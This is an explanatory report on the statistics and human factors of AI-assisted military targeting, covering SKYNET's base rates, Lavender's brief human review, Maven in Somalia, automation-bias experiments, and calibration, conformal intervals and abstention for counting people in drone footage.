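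At El Buur, the analysts settled their disagreement about how many passengers there were before reporting a number, so the disagreement did not appear in the report. Repeated reviews of the video, both before and after the strike, found no woman or child. More experienced analysts later went through the same footage methodically and found both. The earlier reviews had all made the same mistake, though their agreement had looked like confirmation.

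### Why an operator might ignore a correct warning

Software that labels men as women causes the opposite problem. Suppose a program warns the operator whenever it labels anyone in a group "female". Assume each group has 21 adults, errors are independent, and the software mislabels 18 percent of men and 35 percent of women.

A group of 21 men would receive an average of 21 × 0.18, or 3.8, "female" labels. A group of 18 men and 3 women would receive an average of 18 × 0.18 for the men plus 3 × 0.65 for the women, or 5.2. The difference of 1.4 is less than the variation expected by chance, since the number of "female" labels for 21 men typically varies by nearly two from one group to the next.

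At least one "female" label appears in 98 percent of the all-male groups and 99.9 percent of the mixed ones. The warning therefore appears for almost every group, so an operator who sees it learns almost nothing about whether the group includes women.

If one group in ten contains three women and the other nine are all male, 100 groups would produce about 392 "female" labels, of which only about 20, or 5 percent, would be correct. An operator who looked closely at the labelled people would keep finding men. The operator would have good reason to stop checking, and would then ignore the few correct labels too.

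A stricter rule helps a little. If the program warned only when it labelled six or more people "female", it would warn for 16 percent of the all-male groups and 42 percent of the mixed ones. In the same 100 groups, that means about 15 false warnings and 4 correct ones. The operator has more reason to take each warning seriously, but the program now misses 6 of the 10 groups that contain women.

This calculation shows why operators might learn to ignore the warnings, but it isn't evidence that they have. Uruzgan is not an example, because the screeners' reports of children that the crew dismissed were correct, and the published record does not show that false reports had come before them. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If bad light affected everyone in a scene, false "female" labels would cluster in some groups and be absent from others, and an operator might learn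 to distrust the software only in bad light.

### Rare targets and the NSA's search for couriers

A program can have a very low error rate and still be wrong about most of the people it selects. *Bayes' rule* gives the chance that a selected person is a real target. Let *T* mean that someone is a target and *S* that the program selects them. The chance that both are true can be written in two ways:

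P(*T* and *S*) = P(*T* | *S*) × P(*S*) = P(*S* | *T*) × P(*T*)

The vertical bar means "given that". Dividing by P(*S*) gives the rule:

P(*T* | *S*) = P(*S* | *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*S*)

Here P(*T*) is the *base rate*, the share of targets in the population. P(*S*) is the share of the population that the program selects, including both targets and people it selects by mistake. When targets are rare, the people selected by mistake can easily outnumber the targets it finds.

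Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, made this argument about searches for terrorist plots. He also compared the consequences of errors. When a bank's software wrongly flags a transaction as fraud, somebody has to make a phone call, whereas a mistake in choosing whom to attack can be fatal.

The best-known figures come from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides that Edward Snowden leaked, describes a program that searched the records of about 55 million phones in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. Analysts trained the program on the calls and travel of seven known couriers' phones. To test it, they left out each courier in turn, trained it on the others, and compared its score for the missing courier with its scores for 100,000 randomly chosen phones. They assumed none of the random phones belonged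 to a courier.

With the threshold set so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly selected 0.18 percent of the other phones. After the analysts added more training examples from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent. Among 55 million phones, the first rate would produce about 99,000 false alarms, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* The second would produce about 4,400.

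The slides do not give the number of couriers, so the table includes three assumed numbers. For each one, it shows the share of selected phones that would belong to couriers, calculated with Bayes' rule.

| Assumed couriers among 55 million phones | Couriers found | Share correct at 0.18% false alarms | Share correct at 0.008% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
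| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

Unless couriers were very common, most of the selected phones would belong to other people. Even the assumption that the program finds half of the couriers is uncertain, because a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent could plausibly lead it to find three or four out of seven. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told SC Magazine that the NSA had chosen a good algorithm but trained it on insufficient, unrepresentative data and tested it inadequately.

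The slides do not support some readers' conclusion that the program had been killing innocent people, or the claim in *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) that its output is a "death-sentence" for anyone it labels a terrorist. They describe the results as preliminary and report an examination of the 500 highest-scoring phones, not attacks on everyone above a threshold. In a second presentation, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), the courier model is one input among several, and a "human in the loop" evaluates the travel reports. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise also told SC Magazine that he expected the algorithm to have only an advisory role.

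Even in an advisory role, SKYNET could still have influenced the choice of targets. The Intercept (2015) quotes former NSA director Michael Hayden as saying "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations. The NSA declined to say how it used SKYNET's results. The base-rate calculation is correct if its assumptions hold, but there is no public evidence of how many strikes, if any, relied on the program.

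The analysts were encouraged that 21 of the top 500 phones were already under surveillance, when random selection would have produced fewer than one. This suggests the program was finding people who interested the NSA. But people under surveillance are not necessarily couriers, and according to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency.

The highest-scoring person who travelled between Peshawar and Lahore was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders for his work, so he had an innocent reason to travel and make calls as a courier might. He already had a watch-list number, so the accusation apparently did not start with SKYNET. An analyst might have taken his high score as confirming the watch-list entry, although both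 may have been based on the same contacts.

The base rate matters for groups too. Suppose one convoy in fifty carries fighters, and observers correctly classify 90 percent of hostile convoys and 90 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 convoys, they would correctly identify 18 of the 20 hostile ones but also call 98 harmless ones hostile. Only 16 percent of their "hostile" labels would be right. Nobody knows the base rate for vehicles like those at Uruzgan, and the intercepted calls were a reason to think it was higher than usual that morning. But unless the crew knew how often civilians travelled in the dark, they had little reason to treat it as strong evidence of hostility.

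### How a casualty limit selects underestimates

Suppose officers may approve a strike only if its collateral damage estimate is no higher than a set limit. Even if the estimates are right on average, the approved strikes can kill more civilians than officers expect.

In this invented example, a scene holds either 4 or 12 civilians, with equal chance, and a strike would kill them all. The estimate is too low by 4 or too high by 4, also with equal chance and regardless of how many civilians are there. Officers approve strikes with an estimate of 8 or fewer. The four possible cases are equally likely:

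| Civilians present | Estimate | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | Approve |
| 4 | 8 | Approve |
| 12 | 8 | Approve |
| 12 | 16 | Reject |

Across all four cases, the estimates and the true numbers both average 8, so the estimator is unbiased. In the three approved cases, the estimates average (0 + 8 + 8) / 3, or 5.3 civilians, but the true numbers average (4 + 4 + 12) / 3, or 6.7. Over 300 approved strikes, the officers would expect 1,600 deaths and cause about 2,000. A third of the strikes would each kill 12 people, which is above the limit.

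The gap appears because the limit excludes the one case in which the estimate for a scene with 12 civilians is too high, but allows the same scene when the estimate is too low. Without estimation errors, officers would approve only the scenes with 4 civilians.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe a closely related problem. People who choose the option with the best estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if all the estimates are unbiased. A reader's comment on a statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), gives the example of a contract auction, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job.

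An analyst who knew how often each type of scene occurred could correct the average. In the example, an estimate of 0 always means that 4 civilians are present, so the analyst would raise it to 4. An estimate of 8 is equally likely to mean 4 or 12, so it is already right on average. The average estimate for approved strikes would then be 6.7, which is the true average. But half the strikes approved at an estimate of 8 would still hit 12 civilians. To prevent that, officers would need more information about each scene or would have to lower the limit.

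The gap would disappear if the limit were high enough to approve every scene, or if the errors were too small to move any scene's estimate across the limit. It would grow if the estimates also tended to be too low, as some building estimates probably do.

This effect has been inferred by reasoning but not documented. In Kabul in 2021, officers expected a strike to kill no civilians and it killed ten, but a single underestimate does not show that the strike was selected by a limit on expected civilian deaths. To detect the effect, a military would have to compare estimated and actual deaths across all its approved strikes, including those nobody complained about. If actual deaths were higher, the estimates might be too low for all proposed strikes, not only the approved ones. To test this, analysts would also need to check the estimates for strikes that officers rejected, for example by counting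 the people who later left the building.

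## Do operators catch the errors of the systems they use?

Armed forces often respond to concerns about targeting software by pointing out that a person reviews its results before a strike. In experiments, people resisted wrong advice fairly well when they could check it against a picture in front of them. When they had to rely on memory, they usually changed their answer if a machine gave a different one, even though the machine's answers were random. Israeli officers have described a review of AI-selected targets that could not have caught most mistakes. The public record doesn't show whether software made US strikes in Somalia more or less accurate.

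### Trusting a machine too much or too little

*Automation bias*, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead to two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong output, as when an operator accepts the label "male" for a woman in a long coat. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Staff at US Central Command may have made an error of omission before the strike on the school at Minab, since some of them reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

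*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's output even when they have good reason to think it is more reliable than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

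Making a machine more accurate does not eliminate automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more errors from automation bias with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct labels has little reason to study the next one. Greater accuracy may still reduce the number of uncaught errors. If the error rate fell from 10 to 2 percent, and the share of errors that operators caught fell from half to a tenth, the share of labels that were wrong and uncaught would fall from 5 to 1.8 percent.

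### Cadets identifying aircraft

Few experiments on automation bias have involved soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

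In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves. When the AI's advice in those rounds was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, and the public did so 18.2 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent and 15.0 to 21.3 percent, do not overlap.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. This suggests that trained people can use information about a system's reliability. But the description applied to the adviser as a whole, so the result doesn't show how operators would respond to a separate confidence score on each label.

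The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds. That figure is probably too high, and so overstates their algorithm aversion. The cadets' percentage covers 516 rounds, about the number of easier rounds that included any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

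They suggest that military and AI training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. Skill at the task may also explain it. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing, so the public had less reason to trust their own judgement. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

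It is easier to check the identification of an aircraft than the identification of a person as a fighter, because a guide can show the fixed shape of each aircraft type but not what separates a farmer from a fighter. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, which matter when software fails to detect a child and therefore draws no box for an operator to question.

### A robot that disagreed at random

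People deferred to the system far more often in two experiments where they had nothing to check its advice against. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, presented the task as a drone warfare simulation and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

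A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participants at random, although they did not know this. They answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

| Result | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
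| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online group was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. When the robot agreed, people's confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although it agreed or disagreed at random.

The robot's appearance and manner made little difference. Online participants who dealt with a talking humanoid changed their identifications in 67.9 percent of disagreements, compared with 65.1 percent for those who dealt with a plain machine that answered in a text box. A text label on a military display might therefore be almost as persuasive as a talking robot.

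It was understandable that participants changed their minds, given what they knew. Those who did had been only about 50 percent confident, and the online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Their mistake was to assume it was competent without seeing any evidence. Nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. A drone operator may not find out either, if officials record unidentified dead men as enemies.

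The task was a memory test, and nobody had to judge the people in a picture. The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedure. The percentages therefore can't predict how often a drone crew would defer. But the contrast with the aircraft test is plausible, because people have more reason to defer when they cannot check. An operator reviewing a label on a blurred figure is somewhere between the two, because the picture is still on the screen but may not show whether the figure is a man or a woman.

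Neither study compared a group label with marks on each person. A label such as "nine MAMs" is probably harder to question than nine boxes on a picture, because each box shows the operator where to look.

People may also trust a machine on some questions but not others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, many participants doubted that a program could judge right and wrong. One called the adviser "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". An officer with that attitude might reject a machine's recommendation to strike but accept the count and labels that make the strike look lawful.

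An analyst who has spent months reading a program's labels may have learned its mistakes, so a second look without the software does not guarantee an independent opinion. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The bias also affected their answers to ambiguous cases.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

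Kahn and colleagues note that an officer whose procedures require too much trust in an algorithm is not showing automation bias, because the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures. The Israeli intelligence officers quoted in Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024) describe something like this. They said that the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, based on how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as possible targets.

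About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the system. From then on, the sources said, when the system marked someone as a junior militant, officers had to treat that much like an order and did not need to examine the intelligence behind it.

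The 90 percent figure covers only the people Lavender marked, not the militants it missed. If the sample had 300 people, chance alone would leave the true figure between about 87 and 93 percent. The definition of a militant is a bigger source of doubt. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers, so the software learned to select people who communicate as they do. Another, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said that they attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets. Those people were less likely to be militants if the scores are at all informative, so the error rate on those days was probably above 10 percent. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but that is only a rough estimate of how many the system wrongly marked, and the military did not necessarily attack all of them.

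B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to Common Dreams, which quotes him, officers at first checked that the machine had not made an error, but later checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from a voice. If the target was a woman, they assumed the machine had made a mistake, because neither group has women in its military wing.

That check could catch a mistake only if the wrongly marked person was female. But the sources' examples of people typically marked in error included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. Many of these people are men. B. said most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man". The check would catch none of these mistakes, and the military would then bomb the phone's new owner in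 his home with his family.

Nobody has published how many of the people Lavender wrongly marked were women. The table below assumes that Lavender marked 1,000 people, that 900 of them were militants, all men, and that the officers could always tell from a voice whether the person was a man or a woman.

| Women among the 100 people wrongly marked | Wrong targets left after the check | Share of remaining targets that are wrong |
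| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 80 | 8.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 5.3% |

Half of the errors would go uncaught even if half of the wrongly marked people were women. The true share of women was probably lower, because the software looked for people who resembled an all-male group.

One source defended the brief review by saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours, while an hour each would take 37,000. An army that wanted that many targets could not have investigated each one closely without a far larger staff.

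The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition.

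A 2023 lecture is hard to reconcile with part of that denial. According to Abraham, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. The speaker also stressed that people make the final decisions. He was talking about an operation in 2021, so he may have meant an earlier system or one with a different purpose. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

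The dispute over human review is harder to settle. Both accounts could be accurate, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post report, think that early accounts of a review lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. But B. was describing his own work, and practice may have differed between units or changed during the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

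### Strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived

If operators caught most of a system's errors, strikes that used it might harm fewer civilians than strikes without it. Somalia is one of the few places where anyone has tried to check this. Shabibi used Airwars records to compare the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

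| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small, so this is weak evidence of a change. If 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

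US policy also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the near-certainty standard that had applied to strikes there and let officers lower in the chain of command approve them. The military also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without the software.

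Maven may have contributed too, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the rest. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, which is a weaker claim than saying AI increased it.

The death counts are uncertain. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites New America's count of 6 to 31 civilians killed in 219 strikes during Trump's first term. The top of that range is less than half of Airwars' minimum for two of those years. An older Airwars summary, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates that US actions had killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, counting only reports that Airwars graded at least "fair" or that US forces had confirmed. US forces had confirmed five deaths. The new analysis has a minimum of 104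 for four years, so it must include either weaker reports or deaths that Airwars recorded later. Weaker reports could create a false rise if they were more common in the later period, which is possible because local reporters may have paid more attention as the campaign grew.

According to Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, its early models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. They may have done better in Somalia, because engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. She writes that the operational risks of mistakes there "weren't as high", presumably meaning the risks to the military, not to Somalis.

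### The case that AI could reduce civilian harm

Some analysts think AI could reduce misidentifications. One is Larry Lewis, whose study with Vavrichek described US forces mistaking Afghan civilians for fighters. People made the fatal misidentifications at Uruzgan and El Buur without any known help from software. At El Buur, analysts searched every frame of the video only after the strike. A program could do this beforehand, and it would not get tired or frightened. B. made a similar point about Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

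Software can help a crew find civilians even if it is worse at this than a person, provided it makes different mistakes. Suppose a crew misses half of the children in view and a program misses 60 percent. If their errors were independent, together they would miss only 30 percent. The benefit would be smaller if dim light or distance made both miss the same children, and frequent false warnings could lead the crew to ignore the program.

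A program that warns of civilians also carries less risk than one that proposes targets, because a false target can lead to the death of a family, while a false warning usually leads to a delay or a missed opportunity. Delay can still endanger troops who are under attack. Holbrook's participants were less willing to abandon a first answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which suggests that people may accept a machine's warning about civilians more readily than its proposal of a target. The Uruzgan crew did not readily accept the screeners' reports of children, so a warning alone may not be enough when a crew already expects an attack.

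The field evidence that supporters can cite is mostly about efficiency. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Commanders could use the time saved to check targets more carefully or to attack more of them. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). RUSI accepts that AI could improve targeting, but judges that Israel used it in Gaza more for speed than accuracy.

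Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted reply contains no figures to support this. The claim is plausible for software designed to look for civilians, but Maven's record in Somalia is not evidence for it.

The Pentagon could test the claim without attacking anyone. It has video of past strikes in which investigators later identified the dead, along with video of vehicles that turned out to carry fighters. Researchers could show both to crews who did not know the outcomes, give half the crews the software's warnings, and count how many attacks on civilians and on fighters each group called off.

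## What should a system report when it cannot tell who or how many?

A crew needs to know how often a program's warnings are right before it can decide how much weight to give one. A summary like "nine MAMs" doesn't help, because it reads the same whether the estimate was nearly certain or a guess. The program could instead attach a percentage to its claim, give a range of numbers or give no answer. Researchers have tested each of these options on ordinary pictures, but rarely on small groups seen from the air.

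### What "90 percent sure" should mean

A system is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a program reports a 90 percent chance of "no children" for each of 100 scenes, about 90 of those scenes should contain no children. To check this, testers need scenes where somebody knows who was present. They need many such scenes, because over just 100, a perfectly calibrated program could easily be right anywhere from 84 to 96 times.

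A program can be calibrated about individuals and still be badly wrong about groups. Suppose it examines 100 scenes with ten people in each and labels every person "adult" with 95 percent confidence. If 50 of the 1,000 people are children, the labels are right 95 percent of the time. Those children could be spread one to a scene, leaving 50 scenes without children, or they could travel in families with five children each, which would put them all in ten scenes and leave 90 without.

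The individual scores are the same whether the children are scattered or in families, so nobody could work out from the scores alone how often "no children" is true. Multiplying the ten scores together, which assumes the errors are independent, gives 60 percent. That figure is too high if the children are scattered and far too low if they are in families.

The scores also cover only the people the detector found. A child hidden by a van's roof has no score but still makes the claim "no children" false, so testers have to check group claims against everyone in the scene, including anyone the camera missed.

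Even a calibrated claim can be useless. If 90 percent of all scenes contain no children, a program that reports a 90 percent chance of no children for every scene is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help a commander identify the scenes that do contain children.

### Confident wrong counts

A vision-language model calculates a probability for each word or number it might write next, and a display could present that probability as the model's confidence. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, partly on 1,000 counting questions. All three often gave a wrong number a probability above 90 percent.

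*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, a companion paper by Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), describes a picture of three baseball players. The model LLaVA-1.5 answered "Four" with 92 percent confidence, although its attention (the weight it gave to each part of the picture) had formed three separate clusters. They infer that the model had picked out three players but then produced the wrong word. That is plausible, but one picture is weak evidence, especially since both papers found almost no correlation between the pattern of attention and whether an answer was right. That finding also means that an attention heat map highlighting each person in a group is no reason to trust the count.

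Asking a model the same question several times exposes some of these errors. The researchers had each model answer ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. On the baseball picture, they expect the answers to vary between three and four, which would warn a user that the count is doubtful.

In tests on questions about whether an object is in a picture, agreement among the ten samples distinguished a right answer from a wrong one 78 to 81 percent of the time. The model's own probability did so 53 to 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The papers report that sampling also partly helps with counting, but they give no separate figure.

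When all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8 percent of the time, so about one in eleven unanimous answers was wrong. A crew that saw ten matching counts would probably expect better. Sampling also cannot reveal people under a roof, because every answer would leave them out.

A small classifier trained on a model's internal calculations was better at predicting which answers to the object questions were right. It scored above 95 percent on the same measure for two of the models and 74 percent for the third. But it needs access to those calculations, and the papers report no result for counting. Mann and colleagues warn that even a score of 95 percent leaves substantial error. The three models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The larger models may be better calibrated, but an armed force would have to test that on its own footage.

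### How to build a range for a count

A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the true count with a stated frequency. One way to build it is *conformal prediction*, which uses a program's past errors to decide how wide the range should be. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) explains a simple version that relies on examples kept out of the program's training. For a 90 percent interval, testers could proceed like this:

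1. Collect 99 scenes in which the true number of people is known.
2. Run the program on each scene and record the size of its error, ignoring direction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th.
4. For a new scene, subtract that error from the program's count to get the lower limit, and add it to get the upper limit.

Suppose the 90th smallest error is 4. If the program counts 12 people in a new scene, the interval is 8 to 16. If the crew can clearly see 10 separate people, they can raise the lower limit to 10.

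The method works because, if the new scene is the same kind of scene as the 99 test scenes, its unknown error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in a sorted list of all the errors. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of holding one of the first 90 places, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest test error. Counts are whole numbers, so several errors may tie, but ties can only make the interval contain the true number more often.

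The general rule, from *Model-Robust Counterfactual Prediction Method* (2017), is to take the error ranked *β*(*n* + 1), rounded up, where *n* is the number of test scenes and *β* is the desired frequency. With 99 scenes, a 99 percent interval uses the largest error in the test. A 99.5 percent interval needs at least 199 scenes. Even a program that counts poorly gets the guarantee, though with wide intervals, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed or on how the program works (*Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas*, 2022).

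The upper limit matters most for a collateral damage estimate, so testers can instead rank the *shortfall* in each scene, meaning the true number of people minus the program's count. If the 90th smallest shortfall is 3, the program can report a count of 12 as "no more than 15 people, with 90 percent confidence". If the true numbers include only the people visible in each test scene, the interval covers only visible people. To cover passengers as well, testers would need to know how many were in each vehicle.

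### Why the guarantee is only an average

The 90 percent is an average over all scenes, which statisticians call *marginal coverage*. Suppose 80 of 100 scenes show open ground and 20 show orchards, where trees hide people. The interval contains the true number in 78 of the open scenes and 12 of the orchard scenes. That is 90 percent overall, but a commander looking at an orchard has an interval that is right only 60 percent of the time.

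*Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes election forecasts in which intervals from a model trained mostly on urban counties can miss the true result too often in rural ones. Testers could build a separate interval for orchards if they had enough orchard scenes. They cannot keep dividing scenes until each one has its own guarantee, because the intervals often become very wide.

Some methods give harder cases wider intervals. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies conformal prediction to detectors, producing a range for the position of each box and a set of possible labels for each object. A set such as "man or woman" reports uncertainty that a single forced label leaves out. But the guarantee holds only on average, so a detector might do well on large objects and badly on small ones. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*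 (2024) therefore reports its results on street pictures separately for small, medium and large objects. A military test would need the same breakdown, since children and distant people are small in the picture.

In unfamiliar terrain even the average guarantee fails, because the new scene differs in kind from the test scenes. The drone crowd counter that AllGhayth and colleagues tested was off by about 15 people on familiar footage, but in unfamiliar scenes of 129 people or fewer it undercounted by 70 on average. An interval based on the familiar footage would have been far too narrow for most of those scenes, yet a display could still have shown it as a 90 percent interval.

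Adapting the counter to the new footage cut that undercount to about 8. But an adapted counter makes different errors, so its old interval no longer applies. Building a new interval would require true counts from the new place, which may not exist during a campaign.

Scenes that lead to strike decisions may also differ from the scenes used to test the system. If analysts mostly send commanders footage of people travelling at night, test scenes filmed at random will not represent that footage. The casualty limit also skews the selection, because it favours scenes with low estimates. An interval that contains the true count in 90 percent of all scenes could contain it in a smaller share of the scenes that officers approve for attack.

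### Declining to answer

Engineers can widen the intervals to allow for unfamiliar footage, but *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that an interval can become too wide to inform a decision. An estimate of "between 2 and 40 people" may be correct but gives a commander little to act on. In such cases, the paper recommends *abstention*, meaning that the system declines to answer.

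A system that declines to label scenes more often usually has a lower error rate, but it leaves more scenes without a label. In this invented example, a program labels 1,000 scenes and gives each label a score.

| Lowest score accepted | Scenes labelled | Wrong labels | Error rate among labelled scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 49 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 2% |

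Raising the lowest accepted score to 0.95 removes 144 of the 150 wrong labels but also 556 correct ones. This lowers the error rate only if wrong labels tend to score lower than correct ones. If the scores were as uninformative as the probabilities in Mann and colleagues' test, a stricter threshold would remove correct and wrong labels in nearly equal proportions, and the error rate would hardly fall.

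To choose a threshold, somebody has to decide how bad a wrong label is compared with no label. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the best rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If *E* is the harm from a mistake and *c* is the harm from abstaining, the program should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*/*E*. That threshold is 95 percent if a mistake is 20 times as bad as an abstention, and 99 percent if it is 100 times as bad. The rule assumes calibrated scores, and an engineer cannot calculate how much worse a family's death is than an hour's delay.

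Tests on ordinary pictures show that abstaining can reduce errors. The same paper cites a 2017 result on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which a program answered for 60 percent of the pictures. For those pictures, the right label was missing from its five best guesses only 2 percent of the time. Artan and Paul's car-seat software also made far fewer errors when it declined to answer for a fifth of the pictures.

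Programs may have to decline many more questions on unfamiliar material. *SIEVES* (2026) tested abstention on five sets of difficult pictures, including satellite or aerial ones, and measured the share of questions each method could answer while staying below a set error rate. For each set, its main results use the strictest error limit at which at least one method could answer a tenth of the questions. This suggests that under stricter limits, the methods sometimes had to decline more than nine questions in ten.

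There is much less evidence on counting and labelling people from drones. Mbongo and colleagues gave their model an "unknown" answer, but so few of their pictures had that label that the model could hardly learn when to use it. An engineer could instead withhold any label whose score falls near the middle of a scale from 0 (male) to 1 (female). Women seen at 60 degrees from 40 to 80 metres scored 0.61 on average, and men 0.18, so many of the women's scores were probably near the middle. Withholding these labels would turn some women wrongly labelled "male" into "unknown", and a group with many unknowns would be more likely to include women.

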